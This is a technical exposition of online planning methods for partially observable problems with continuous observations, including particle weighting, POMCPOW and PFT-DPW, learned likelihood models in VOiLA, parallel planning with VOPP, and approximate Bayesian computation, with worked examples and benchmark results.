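An agent on a line of whole-number positions has to stop at position 0, but it doesn't know where it is. After each move it receives a real-valued reading of its position. The reading's error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the agent's distance from a light at position 10. The reading is therefore almost exact in the light, but its error has a standard deviation of 10 at the target. The agent can move by 1 or by 10 in either direction, and its moves never fail. Each move has a reward of −1. Stopping at the target gives 100, and stopping anywhere else gives −100.

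*Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) used this problem, called Light-Dark, to show why POMCP and DESPOT fail when observations are continuous. A good agent first walks away from the target to the light, learns its position there, and then moves back by 10.

QMDP, which assumes that the agent will know the state after its next action, never makes this detour to learn the agent's position. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be at −1, 0 or 1, there is no discounting, and stopping always ends the run. Stopping immediately is worth −33 on average. QMDP values a move of 1 at 98 and a move of 10 towards the light at 97.3, so it moves by 1. At the next step it moves back for the same reason. It stops only when it is 99% sure of being at the target, and near the target it would take about 400 readings to reduce the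 standard error to half a position. Going to the light first is actually worth about 97. If the agent arrives at position 10, it immediately knows where it is, and if it arrives at 9 or 11, it knows after one more move.

### One particle per branch

POMCP collects particles at a node from simulations that share the node's exact history, but real-valued observations never repeat. Every simulation therefore starts a new branch after its first action, and the tree never grows beyond one layer of observations.

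Progressive widening makes the tree deeper by limiting the number of branches. A node with $N$ visits may have at most about

$$kN^{\alpha}$$

children, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants chosen in advance and $\alpha$ is below 1. With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is 20 children after 100 visits and 200 after 10,000, so the average number of visits per child rises from 5 to 50. Once a node has reached its limit, the planner reuses one of the existing observations instead of adding a new one. Double progressive widening (DPW) applies a limit of this kind to actions as well, which makes it possible to search among continuous actions.

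POMCP with DPW builds a deeper tree, but each observation node still contains only the state that produced its reading. Every later visit continues from that state. Below the root, the planner therefore chooses actions as if the agent could see the state, which is the mistake that QMDP makes. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that the values computed by a slightly modified version of this planner converge to the QMDP values. After $n$ simulations with a search depth of $d$, the difference is at most of order

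$$n^{-1/(10d-7)}.$$

More computing time only brings the planner closer to the wrong answer, and very slowly. At depth 3, halving this bound takes about eight million times as many simulations.

The experiments agree with the theorem. In Light-Dark, QMDP had an average reward of −6.4, POMCP with DPW −7.3 and DESPOT −6.8, each with a standard error of 1.0. DESPOT has the same weakness because two of its scenarios stay together in the tree only if they produce the same observation.

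Rounding the readings is an obvious remedy and works very well in Light-Dark, where POMCP with rounded readings scored 61.1, more than any other planner in the 2017 test. But the number of possible observations grows exponentially with the number of readings received at once. Eight readings, each divided into ten intervals, have 100 million combinations. In a submarine problem with eight sonar readings, Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that POMCP with discretised observations did no better than QMDP.

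### Weighting the particles

A planner can avoid the need for exact matches by calculating how probable the reading is for each particle. A weighted particle filter represents the belief by states $s_i$ with weights $w_i$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, it updates each particle in two steps:

1. It runs the simulator from $s_i$ to draw a next state $s_i'$, and ignores the simulated observation.
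2. It multiplies the weight by the observation density, $w_i' = w_i\, Z(o \mid a,s_i')$.

Dividing the new weights by their sum makes them add up to 1.

Suppose three equally weighted particles are at positions 0, 1 and 2 after a move, and the agent receives a reading of 1.2 from a sensor whose error always has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Particle | Distance from the reading | Density of the reading | New weight |
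|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.22 |

This method is a form of importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and then corrects them with weights. The correct weight is the probability under the distribution that the planner wants, divided by the probability under the distribution that it sampled from. Here the planner wants a pair of states $s, s'$ from the updated belief, but the simulator draws the pair without taking the reading into account. The ratio is

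$$\frac{Z(o \mid a,s')\,T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)\,/\Pr(o \mid b,a)}{T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)} = \frac{Z(o \mid a,s')}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The transition probability cancels, so the planner has to sample transitions but never evaluate $T$. The observation density remains, and the planner must be able to evaluate it for any reading and any state. The denominator is the same for every particle, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled, as does any constant factor by which the formula for $Z$ is wrong.

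The three particles now carry less information than three equally weighted ones would. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where the weights add up to 1. It equals the number of particles if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. Here it is about 1.7.

When the effective sample size gets too small, most filters resample by drawing a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which duplicates the likely ones and drops the others. Repeated resampling can cause the same loss of distinct states as in Battleship. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss impoverishment.

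A weighted filter produces a belief even when none of its particles fits the reading. If the reading in the example had been 6, all three densities would have been tiny, but the particle at 2 would still have received more than 99.99% of the weight. A very low average density before rescaling is a sign of this problem. This average estimates the normaliser from Bayes' rule, and it is 0.33 for the reading of 1.2 but about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the reading of 6.

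Planners used weighted particles long before POMCP. *Monte Carlo POMDPs* (Thrun, 1999) combined them with a learned value function. In one test, "heaven" was in one of two corners and "hell" was in the other. The agent had to reach heaven, but could find out which corner it was in only by first visiting a "priest" in a third corner. The planner reliably learned to visit the priest within 17 practice runs, which took about half an hour on a Pentium PC.

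Requiring $Z$ excludes problems for which the planner has only a simulator. Sunberg and Kochenderfer accept this limitation, but note that standard particle filters, which roboticists use widely, also require $Z$. They add that an approximate density may be good enough, and that POMCP also needs more than a simulator in practice, since it relies on hand-written rules to create new particles. They doubt that any planner could work without some way of measuring how well a state fits a history.

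Even a known density can be infinite or slow to evaluate. In Light-Dark, the error at position 10 has a standard deviation of zero, which would make the density infinite, so Lim and colleagues add a small constant. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests a slow density in a two-dimensional Light-Dark problem. The sensor model for each coordinate combines 2,500 bell curves, so scoring one particle means evaluating 5,000 of them. The faster version replaces them with a single bell curve per coordinate, with the same standard deviation.

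### POMCPOW, PFT-DPW and Sparse-PFT

POMCPOW, short for "partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening", adds weights to POMCP's search. At each step down the tree, it works as follows:

1. It chooses an action with UCB1, after adding a new action if the widening limit allows.
2. It runs the simulator from the current state and gets a next state, a reading and a reward.
3. If the limit on observations allows, it creates a branch for the new reading. Otherwise it discards the reading and picks an existing one, favouring those that the simulator has produced more often.
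4. It adds the next state to the chosen branch, with the density of that branch's reading as its weight.
5. If the branch is new, it estimates the remaining reward with a rollout. Otherwise it draws a state from the branch in proportion to the weights and continues from there.

Suppose a branch has the reading 1.2, and three simulations have reached it in states 0, 1 and 2. With the sensor from the example, the next step continues from state 1 with probability 0.73. The planner must therefore find an action that works reasonably well for all three states, so it can account for the benefit of going to the light. A new branch starts with only one particle and collects more as the search revisits it.

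The other planner that Sunberg and Kochenderfer proposed, particle filter trees with double progressive widening (PFT-DPW), simulates whole beliefs. Each node contains a fixed number of weighted particles. To create a child, the planner draws one particle, simulates a reading from it, and updates the whole set with a weighted particle filter. Every new node starts with a usable belief, but creating it takes one simulator call per particle. Sunberg and Kochenderfer used 20 particles in all their problems.

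Lim and colleagues later introduced Sparse-PFT, a simpler version of PFT-DPW that gives each action a fixed maximum number of observation branches instead of letting the number grow. Sparse-PFT is the ordinary tree search used when states are visible, with a set of particles in place of the state.

A planner that simulates whole sets of particles can also handle rewards that depend on the belief itself. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2020), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, give the example of an agent in a museum that earns a reward when it is sufficiently sure where a visitor is. An ordinary expected reward is an average over states, so a planner can estimate it from one state at a time. Certainty can't be estimated this way. If the visitor is equally likely to be in any of three rooms, the highest probability is 0.33, but an estimate from a single particle is always 1. Thomas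 and colleagues therefore move a small group of particles through the tree in each simulation and weight them by the observation probabilities. They prove that their method converges if the reward changes continuously with the belief, so the proof doesn't cover a reward with a sharp threshold, such as the museum's.

### How close particle beliefs come to true beliefs

A planner that uses $C$ particles per belief solves a slightly different problem from the original. Lim and colleagues call this new problem the particle belief MDP. Its states are sets of $C$ weighted particles, its rewards are weighted averages, and its transitions are particle filter updates with simulated readings. Its states are fully observable, so any MDP planner can solve it.

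Let $Q^*$ be the optimal action values of the original POMDP and $Q_C^*$ those of the particle version. Lim and colleagues proved that for any $\lambda > 0$, a large enough number of particles gives

$$\left|Q^*(b,a) - Q_C^*(\bar b,a)\right| \le \frac{2\lambda}{1-\gamma}$$

with high probability, where $\bar b$ is a set of particles drawn from the belief $b$. The probability that the bound fails is of order

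$$C^{H} e^{-\kappa C},$$

where $H$ is the horizon and $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the problem and on $\lambda$. The exponential eventually outweighs the other factor, so adding particles makes a failure as unlikely as desired.

The proof compares $Q^*$ and $Q_C^*$ with the output of a version of sparse sampling that uses weighted particles. The output is close to $Q_C^*$ because the method is ordinary sparse sampling applied to the particle belief MDP. It is also close to $Q^*$ because weighted averages over many particles are close to averages over the true belief. Each difference is at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, so $Q^*$ and $Q_C^*$ differ by at most $2\lambda/(1-\gamma)$. The method is used only in the proof and would be far too slow in practice.

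So a planner that finds nearly optimal actions for the particle version also finds nearly optimal actions for the POMDP. The guarantee for a whole run assumes that the agent updates its real belief exactly between decisions.

The theorem requires a finite number of actions, bounded rewards, a finite horizon, a simulator and an observation density that the planner can evaluate. It also requires a limit on the importance weights. For a path of states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the readings received along the way, the weight is

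$$\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} Z(o_i \mid a_i,s_i)}{\text{average of this product over all simulated paths}}.$$

Let $d_\infty$ be the highest value this ratio can take. It measures how sharply the observations discriminate between states, and it equals 1 if the observations carry no information. In the example with three particles, the particle at position 1 has a ratio of 2.2.

The bound depends on the horizon and $d_\infty$ but not on the number of states or possible observations, so it holds for continuous problems too. However, the required number of particles is very large. Suppose there are three actions, the planner looks three steps ahead, and $d_\infty$ is 10. To keep the difference below half of the largest possible value with 95% confidence, the formulas of Lim and colleagues require about 13 million particles. If $d_\infty$ is 20, they require 54 million.

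A large state space can also affect the bound indirectly, because $d_\infty$ multiplies across independent readings. If ten independent readings can each favour a state by a factor of two, their combined factor is 1,024, whether the agent receives them at once or over ten steps. In some common models, $d_\infty$ is unbounded. If the belief is a normal distribution over a line and the sensor has normal errors, a reading far out in the tail can be arbitrarily improbable overall and still fit some state perfectly. The theorem then does not apply, although the filter may work well for the readings the agent is likely to get.

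The theorem compares two problems and doesn't show how quickly a tree search solves either. Kong and Indelman give such a result for continuous observations. Their planner, Voro-POMCPOW, divides the possible readings at each node into cells around a limited number of centres and treats all readings in a cell alike. The grouping and the search each add error, and they bound both errors after a finite number of simulations. They note that POMCPOW and similar planners had no guarantee of this kind.

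Continuous actions are a separate difficulty because the planner has to find good ones among infinitely many. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) uses cells around the actions already tried to choose where to look for new ones. It combines this rule with sparse sampling in a solver that provably converges to the optimum, and with POMCPOW in a more practical solver.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) adopts the conditions of the particle belief theorem for a planner that evaluates each step by the average of its worst outcomes instead of the average reward. Its error bound also shrinks with more particles and grows with depth.

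### The 2022 benchmark

Lim and colleagues tested the planners on Light-Dark, Laser Tag and two further problems, with one second of planning per step.

In Sub Hunt, a submarine tracks an enemy submarine on a 20-by-20 grid. The tracking submarine's passive sonar works only at short range. An active ping detects the enemy at any distance but also alerts it, which lowers the chance of a hit from 100% to 60%. A hit gives a reward of 100.

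In VDP Tag, an agent chases a target across a two-dimensional plane. The target follows the Van der Pol equations, a standard model of an oscillating system. The agent can choose any direction, though a variant allows only 20. Its normal readings are nearly useless, but at each step it can get accurate ones for a penalty of 5. Catching the target gives a reward of 100.

The table shows rewards averaged over 1,000 runs for Light-Dark and Sub Hunt and over 5,000 for the others. AdaOPS is a planner that merges similar observation branches.

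| Planner | Light-Dark | Sub Hunt | Laser Tag | VDP Tag | VDP Tag, 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 60.6 | 73.5 | −10.3 | 26.3 | 24.2 |
| PFT-DPW | 56.9 | 84.9 | −8.99 | 25.4 | 13.7 |
| Sparse-PFT | 58.9 | 86.0 | −8.96 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| AdaOPS | 61.7 | 81.3 | −9.33 | not run | 2.0 |
| QMDP | 3.28 | 28.0 | −10.4 | not run | not run |
| POMCP | −14.86 | 30.0 | −16.0 | not run | not run |
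| Random actions | −85.0 | 4.20 | −51.0 | −66.8 | −66.6 |

In Light-Dark and Sub Hunt, every planner that weights its particles scored far above QMDP and POMCP. The weighted planners differed much less from each other, and their ranking changed from problem to problem. In Sub Hunt, the two planners that simulate whole beliefs did best. Lim and colleagues gave them a good rollout policy based on QMDP, and with it they came close to their final scores within a hundredth of a second.

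In VDP Tag with free choice of direction, Sparse-PFT fell well behind because it does not add new actions during the search. With 20 directions, it did better than PFT-DPW but worse than POMCPOW. The simulator solves differential equations at every call, so moving a whole set of particles for every action takes much of the one second available. POMCPOW moves one particle at a time, so it can search deeper.

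QMDP did as well as POMCPOW in Laser Tag, where the robot gets useful readings whatever it does. In a similar case from the 2017 experiments, a car had to change lanes among drivers of unknown temperament. DESPOT scored 36.0, POMCPOW 30.9 and PFT-DPW 21.4. The car learned enough about the other drivers just by driving, so searching deeper helped more than improving the belief.

Light-Dark is easy for a person who understands it. Lim and colleagues wrote a simple rule that steers to the light and then moves back by 10. It scored 62.0, at least as good as every planner in the table. Liang and colleagues also call a two-dimensional version the easiest of their test problems. Light-Dark is useful mainly for checking whether a planner will give up reward now for information later.

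The number of particles mattered less in practice than the theorem might suggest. Sparse-PFT performed best in Light-Dark and Sub Hunt with fewer than ten particles, though in the other problems it kept improving as the number grew. Increasing the planning time from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds lowered POMCPOW's score in Light-Dark, possibly because some of its branches still contained a single particle and made it too confident.

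More recent planners learn to represent beliefs. Solinas and colleagues replace the particles at each node with a list of numbers computed by a neural network. To update the belief, the planner generates fresh particles from this list, moves them with the simulator, weights them with $Z$ and converts them into a new list. Because each update starts with fresh particles, impoverishment doesn't build up.

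An earlier learned planner, BetaZero, summarized each set of particles for its networks using only averages and standard deviations. These can be the same for a belief that exactly one of two cells contains an object and a belief that both or neither do. On six versions of RockSample, Light-Dark and PocMan, the new planner was the best or close to it, while BetaZero, POMCPOW, DESPOT and AdaOPS each fell far behind on at least one. The new planner has to train its networks first, and it still needs the observation density.

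### A likelihood inside the simulator

A planner can define an observation density without using it to weight particles. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) uses POMCP to control the camera of a drone searching for a helipad. Airspace rules prevent the drone from flying closer, so it pans, tilts and zooms the camera instead. A wide view covers more ground, but the helipad may then be too small for the image-recognition software to find.

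Rasul and Yoon's observation model gives the probability of a correct detection for each apparent size of the helipad, and the probability of a false alarm. If the software finds the helipad, the position and size it reports have normally distributed errors. They put this model inside the simulator to generate observations. They divide the image into a grid so that simulated and real observations can match exactly, and then update the belief by rejection.

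This is an inefficient way to use a known density. A scan window ten cells wide allows 385 different detections plus the result "nothing found". On average, rejection takes as many simulator calls per particle as there are possible observations, so updating Rasul and Yoon's 11,500 particles would take about 4.4 million calls. Weighting would take 11,500 density evaluations and would not need the grid. Rasul and Yoon suggest moving to a continuous planner such as POMCPOW.

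They tested the method only in simulation. At an altitude of 100 metres, simpler search methods did as well as POMCP or better, since the helipad was easy to see. At 350 metres, POMCP scored higher than all of them in each of three simulated towns. POMCP needed more runs of the recognition software than most of the alternatives, and moving the lens takes time, so they advise against using POMCP when speed matters more than accuracy.

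### States with many dimensions

Weights become more uneven as the number of dimensions grows. In the example with three particles, the effective sample size was 57% of the number of particles. If a state had ten independent coordinates and each coordinate's reading reduced the effective sample size by the same factor, only 0.3% would remain, so 10,000 particles would have an effective sample size of about 33.

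Rao-Blackwellized planning reduces this loss by sampling only part of the state. Each particle stores a probability distribution over the rest, which the planner updates with exact or nearly exact formulas. The name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem, according to which replacing a random quantity with its average, given what is known, can't make an estimate more variable.

*Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* applies the idea to a robot that searches a building for victims. The robot doesn't know its exact position, the positions of the landmarks, or which landmarks have a victim nearby. If its path were known, each landmark could be treated separately. Each particle therefore contains one possible path and, for each landmark, a bell curve for its position and a probability that a victim is nearby. An extended Kalman filter updates the bell curve, and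 Bayes' rule updates the probability.

A particle's weight is now the density of the reading, averaged over the distributions the particle stores. The planner needs a formula for this average, not just a way to evaluate $Z$ at one state. The model's detection probability follows a particular S-shaped curve partly because the average of that curve over a bell curve has an exact formula.

The planner also uses averages when it simulates the future. Suppose a particle gives a landmark a 30% chance of having a victim, and finding one is worth 100. A planner that draws the victim's presence at random gets either 0 or 100, and needs about 2,100 draws to bring the standard error down to 1. The Rao-Blackwellized planner uses the expected value, 30. For continuous quantities, it computes the average as a weighted sum over a few chosen points.

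In the experiments, ten of these particles estimated the positions of the robot and the landmarks more accurately than 10,000 ordinary ones, and 50 were nearly as accurate as any larger number tested. Each particle takes longer to update, but reaching the same accuracy takes less computing time in total.

The tree search also became more efficient. POMCPOW with ordinary particles needed 1,500 simulations per decision to earn about as much reward as the new planner did with 100. A third version, which used the better particles but still drew the landmarks at random during the search, did only slightly better with 500 simulations than the new planner did with 100. Much of the improvement therefore came from averaging inside the tree.

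The method depends on a state that splits in this way and on averages that are quick to compute. Many robots store a map as a grid of cells, each free or occupied. Updating each cell's probability is easy, but a laser reading depends on all the cells along the beam, so a beam that crosses 20 cells requires averaging over about a million combinations. Drawing each cell at random is fast but produces chequered maps, and the robot then plans around obstacles that a real building wouldn't have. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning* suggests that learned models of laser sensors might generate realistic maps.

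## Robots with learned simulators: estimating a density that is not given

A four-legged robot has to find a jerry can hidden behind one of two cardboard boxes in a small room. It knows only roughly where the boxes are. Each observation is a laser scan that gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 36 directions. A physics engine can simulate these scans but can't return their density, which a planner needs to weight its particles.

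*VOiLA* uses this task to test a method that learns the missing density from simulated data, together with a fast replacement for the physics engine. Speed matters because the planner runs tens of thousands of simulations for every decision. In a related navigation task, collecting 50,000 transitions from the engine took 37 minutes, or about 23 per second.

### Learning three models

The developers run the robot in the physics engine with random actions and record the state, action, next state and observation at each step. The engine knows the true state, so the data include what the real robot can't see. The actions don't depend on any reward, so models trained on these data can serve several tasks. VOiLA trains three neural networks on them.

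| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Transition sampler | State, action, random noise | A possible next state |
| Observation sampler | Next state, action, random noise | A possible observation |
| Likelihood model | Next state, action, observation | A score for how well they fit together |

Both samplers start out as diffusion models, which are neural networks that generate data by removing noise. During training, a program adds noise of varying strength to real examples, and the network learns to separate the noise from the example. To generate a new example, the program starts from pure noise, and the network removes the noise in many small steps. Here the network also receives the state and action, so it produces a plausible next state.

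Diffusion models can represent distributions with several peaks, which are common when legs touch the ground, but the many steps make them slow. VOiLA therefore trains a smaller network, $f_T$, to reproduce the result in a single step. This is called distillation. Both networks receive the same noise $\omega$, and training minimises the average squared difference between their outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat s' - f_T(s,a,\omega) \big\rVert^2,$$

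where $\hat s'$ is the diffusion model's output. Sharing the noise is essential. If the small network had to predict the recorded next states without it, the squared error would push it towards their average. For a robot that slides off an obstacle to either the left or the right, the average would be a position inside the obstacle. The diffusion sampler adds no further randomness after the initial noise, so each $\omega$ has exactly one correct output.

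In the navigation task, distillation raised the speed from 8,200 to 860,000 transitions per second and from 18,000 to 1.2 million observations per second. The larger gain is 105-fold, well short of the "nearly three orders of magnitude" in the abstract. The small networks copy the diffusion models slightly inaccurately, with outputs that typically differ by 0.15 standard deviations for states and 0.27 for observations.

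The robot in the navigation task has a camera, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. So VOiLA first trains a pair of networks to compress images into short codes and restore them. The observation sampler then generates only the codes.

*Compositional Learning-based Planning for Vision POMDPs* (Deglurkar, Lim and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier method, Visual Tree Search (VTS). VTS already had separate networks for generating and scoring images, and combined them with PFT-DPW, the planner that simulates whole sets of particles. It assumed a known transition model. A third network proposes likely states for an image, and the scoring network is trained to give the true state a higher score than these proposals. During operation, the proposals also replace some of the particles, so the filter can recover states it has lost.

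### Why a sampler does not provide a density

The observation sampler calculates $o = f_Z(s',a,\omega)$. As with any simulator, computing a density from it requires finding every random input $\omega$ that produces the observed scan. Because the noise is continuous, one must also correct for how much the network stretches or compresses it around each $\omega$. This is easy for a simple sensor. With $o = s' + 0.5\,\omega$, a position of 1 and a reading of 1.2 give $\omega = 0.4$. The standard normal density at 0.4 is 0.368, and dividing by the stretching factor of 0.5 gives 0.737, the density used for the same particle in the Light-Dark example.

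A large neural network usually can't be inverted in this way, and many different values of $\omega$ may lead to nearly the same scan. Another problem arises if the sampler turns, for example, 20 random numbers into an image of 3,072 numbers. The images it can produce then form a surface of at most 20 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of all images. A real photograph will almost never lie on this surface, so its density would be zero in every state, even if the generated images look perfect.

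### Why an unnormalised likelihood is enough

A density must integrate to 1 over all possible observations, which is hard to ensure for a neural network with 36 inputs from a scanner. A particle filter doesn't require this, because any factor common to all particles cancels when the weights are normalized. Suppose two particles have equal weights, and the density of the actual scan is 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The new weights are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If a model returns 30 and 10 instead, the weights are still 30/40 = 0.75 and 10/40 = 0.25.

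VOiLA trains its likelihood model $\ell$ with a kind of multiple-choice test. From a batch of $B$ recorded examples, the model takes one state and action and scores all $B$ observations. Training raises the score of the observation that really belongs to this state relative to the others:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{\ell(s'_i,a_i,o_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\ell(s'_i,a_i,o_j)}}.$$

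With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the result is

$$e^{\ell(s',a,o)} = k(s',a)\,\frac{Z(o \mid a,s')}{m(o)},$$

where $m(o)$ is the density of the observation in the training data as a whole. All particles are compared with the same observation, so $m(o)$ cancels. The factor $k(s',a)$ is more troublesome. It multiplies all $B$ options in a test by the same amount, so the loss doesn't determine it, and it can differ from state to state. If $k$ were 1 for the first particle and 3 for the second, both would have a score of 0.6 and the filter would learn nothing from the scan.

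*VOiLA* describes the missing factor only as a normalising constant. The method works in the experiments, so $k$ probably varies little there, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. One remedy would be to reverse the test and have the model pick the right state for a given observation. Another would be to estimate $k$ for each state by averaging $e^{\ell}$ over many observations from the training data, and divide by it.

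VOiLA also softens the weights by using $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ set to 1 or 1.25 in the experiments. At $\lambda = 1.25$, the 3 to 1 ratio in the example becomes 2.4 to 1, and the weights become 0.71 and 0.29. This preserves more distinct particles, but the robot learns less from each observation than Bayes' rule allows.

### Planning in parallel

The learned samplers run on a graphics processor, which is fast when it can apply the same operation to thousands of inputs at once. VOiLA therefore uses VOPP, the parallel planner by Hoerger and colleagues.

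POMCP's rule for choosing actions, UCB1, is hard to run in parallel. If 50,000 simulations start together, they all read the same visit counts and averages, so they choose the same action. Earlier parallel planners make simulations wait for each other's updates or add temporary penalties, called virtual losses, so that they choose different actions. Waiting wastes time, and the penalties bias the search.

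VOPP avoids both problems because its simulations draw their actions at random. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\eta\Psi(b,a)}$, where $\Psi$ is a stored preference and $\eta$ is a constant. After each round of simulations, the planner updates all the preferences:

$$\Psi_{\text{new}}(b,a) = \Psi(b,a) - V(b) + Q(b,a), \qquad V(b) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{a} e^{\eta\Psi(b,a)}.$$

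Subtracting $V(b)$ affects all actions equally, so an action becomes more likely relative to the others only if its $Q$ is higher than theirs. Suppose two actions have values that differ by 1, and $\eta = 2$, as in the experiments. The probability of the better action rises from 0.5 to 0.88 after one round and 0.98 after two. If the values differ by only 0.1, reaching 0.88 takes ten rounds. The planner doesn't have to find the best action at any node during the search. When the search ends, it picks the action with the highest preference at the root.

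VOPP stores the whole tree in three tables, one each for beliefs, actions and preferences. In each round it extends the tree by one level, then works back to the root, updating all the nodes at each depth in a single operation. According to *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, in fully observable problems the error bounds for gradual updates of this kind depend on the average error instead of the largest one, which suggests that the updates tolerate inaccurate estimates well.

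On the two-robot RockSample problem, VOPP scored 50.0 with 0.05 seconds per move, more than HyP-DESPOT scored with 1 second. The claim that VOPP is at least 20 times as efficient is based on this result. In the navigation problem with two gates, VOPP did about as well in 0.01 seconds as HyP-DESPOT did in 1 second. VOPP also handled a larger RockSample problem with 3,025 joint actions, on which the other planners' programs crashed.

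Hoerger and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a hall with 300 people, each either shy or curious. The robot could infer these traits from how people moved, and could yell to make them back away. It reached the other side in all 250 runs. Among shy people it took 77 steps on average and had no collisions. Among curious people it took 124 steps, yelled 12 times and had 0.8 collisions per run.

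The original VOPP replaces continuous observations with a fixed set of examples chosen in advance. VOiLA instead uses progressive widening, as POMCPOW does, and weights the states in each branch with the likelihood model. The likelihood model thus affects the search as well as the belief update after a real observation.

### VOiLA's results

*VOiLA* compares the method with VTS and two reinforcement learning methods. DreamerV3 learns a model of the world and trains a policy inside it. RSAC-D trains a policy directly, using a neural network with memory in place of a belief. Each method had about the same total time for collecting data and training.

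In the first task, a simulated robot doesn't know which of two floors it is on, and the correct goal depends on the floor. The robot can identify its floor only by measuring its distance to the walls in four directions. VOiLA and both reinforcement learning methods succeeded in all 100 runs, and VTS succeeded in 88. RSAC-D had the highest average reward, 64.4, compared with 60.3 for VOiLA. VOiLA used 50,000 transitions, and the others used between 900,000 and 32 million. Using fewer transitions had little practical value here, since VOiLA's data took less than a second to collect and its training took 28 minutes.

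In the second task, a four-legged robot with a camera must cross rough terrain to reach a goal. Two internal walls can stand in any of five layouts, and the robot doesn't know which. All methods were trained only on layouts 1 and 2. Each reinforcement learning method used 600,000 training transitions, and the planners used 50,000. The table shows success rates over 50 runs.

| Layout | VOiLA | DreamerV3 | RSAC-D | VTS |
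|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, used in training | 94% | 86% | 94% | 14% |
| 3, new | 98% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| 4, new | 84% | 46% | 70% | 32% |
| 5, new | 88% | 40% | 48% | 42% |

In layout 3 the robot has to go south, but both training layouts require it to go north. Longer training didn't help the reinforcement learning methods in layout 3. With 2.6 million transitions, RSAC-D dropped to 46% in layout 4 and 38% in layout 5. It had learned to cut a corner more closely, which worked in the training layouts but caused collisions where the gap was narrower.

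The planners have an advantage over the reinforcement learning policies, which aren't told what layouts are possible. The planners' model includes all five layouts as possible states, so they can consider layout 3 before seeing any evidence for it. This probably explains why even VTS reached 74% on layout 3. But VTS had the same training data as VOiLA and used VOiLA's transition sampler, so VOiLA's lead over VTS must come from its observation models or its planner.

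VOiLA planned for one second per step in both tasks, while the trained policies responded in a hundredth of a second.

In the search for the jerry can, VOiLA planned for 1.5 seconds per step on a real robot, using models trained only in simulation. It succeeded in all ten runs, five for each hiding place, although the developers moved the boxes between runs. In one run the robot first settled on the wrong place, then explored further and found the can. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. No other method was tested on the real robot.

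### Bins and near matches

A designer can avoid training a likelihood model by comparing observations less strictly. The simplest way is to group them into bins. If the agent uses the probability of the whole bin, Bayes' rule gives the correct belief given that bin, but the agent loses the detail within it. Even dividing each of the 36 laser distances into only "near" and "far" gives $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, combinations.

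A planner can also bin observations by their meaning instead of their raw numbers. The planner in *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026) creates one branch for each physical property that the robot might infer from a measurement. After a real measurement, the robot updates its belief with a learned likelihood for the full data, so the bins affect only how well it plans.

Another method, approximate Bayesian computation, first used in population genetics, keeps the raw numbers but accepts near matches. For a belief update, it works like POMCP's rejection sampling, except that the simulated observation only has to be within a tolerance $\delta$ of the real one.

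The Kalman filter example shows the effect of the tolerance. Before the reading, the robot's position has a normal distribution with mean 15 metres and variance 4. The sensor reads 16 metres and has an error variance of 1.

| Tolerance | Mean position | Standard deviation | Simulator calls for 1,000 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 15.61 | 1.24 | 1,700 |
| 1 m | 15.75 | 1.00 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 m | 15.79 | 0.92 | 6,200 |
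| 0.1 m | 15.80 | 0.90 | 31,000 |
| Exact update | 15.80 | 0.89 | none |

A wide tolerance has the same effect as a worse sensor, so the robot's estimate of its position stays closer to its prediction and is less certain. Halving the tolerance from 1 metre to 0.5 reduces the error in the mean to about a quarter, from 0.052 to 0.013, and doubles the number of calls. Barber, Voss and Webster (2013), in *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, proved that in general, for small tolerances, the bias is proportional to $\delta^2$ and the computation per particle is proportional to $\delta^{-q}$, where $q$ is the number of values in an observation.

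Too small a tolerance wastes computation. With 1,000 particles, the mean has a random error of about 0.03 metres, which is larger than the bias at a tolerance of 0.5. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 requires five times as much computation for almost no gain. *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) makes the same argument against the common advice to choose the smallest tolerance that the available computing time allows.

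With the best choice of tolerance, the total error is proportional to

$$\text{cost}^{-2/(q+4)}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many simulator calls when the observation is a single reading, and a million times as many when it consists of 36 readings. In ordinary sampling it takes four times as many, whatever the dimension. Designers often reduce the observation to a few summary numbers, but this adds further error if the summary leaves out relevant information. *Sequential Bayesian inference for implicit hidden Markov models and current limitations* (2015) warns that the resulting bias is very hard to quantify.

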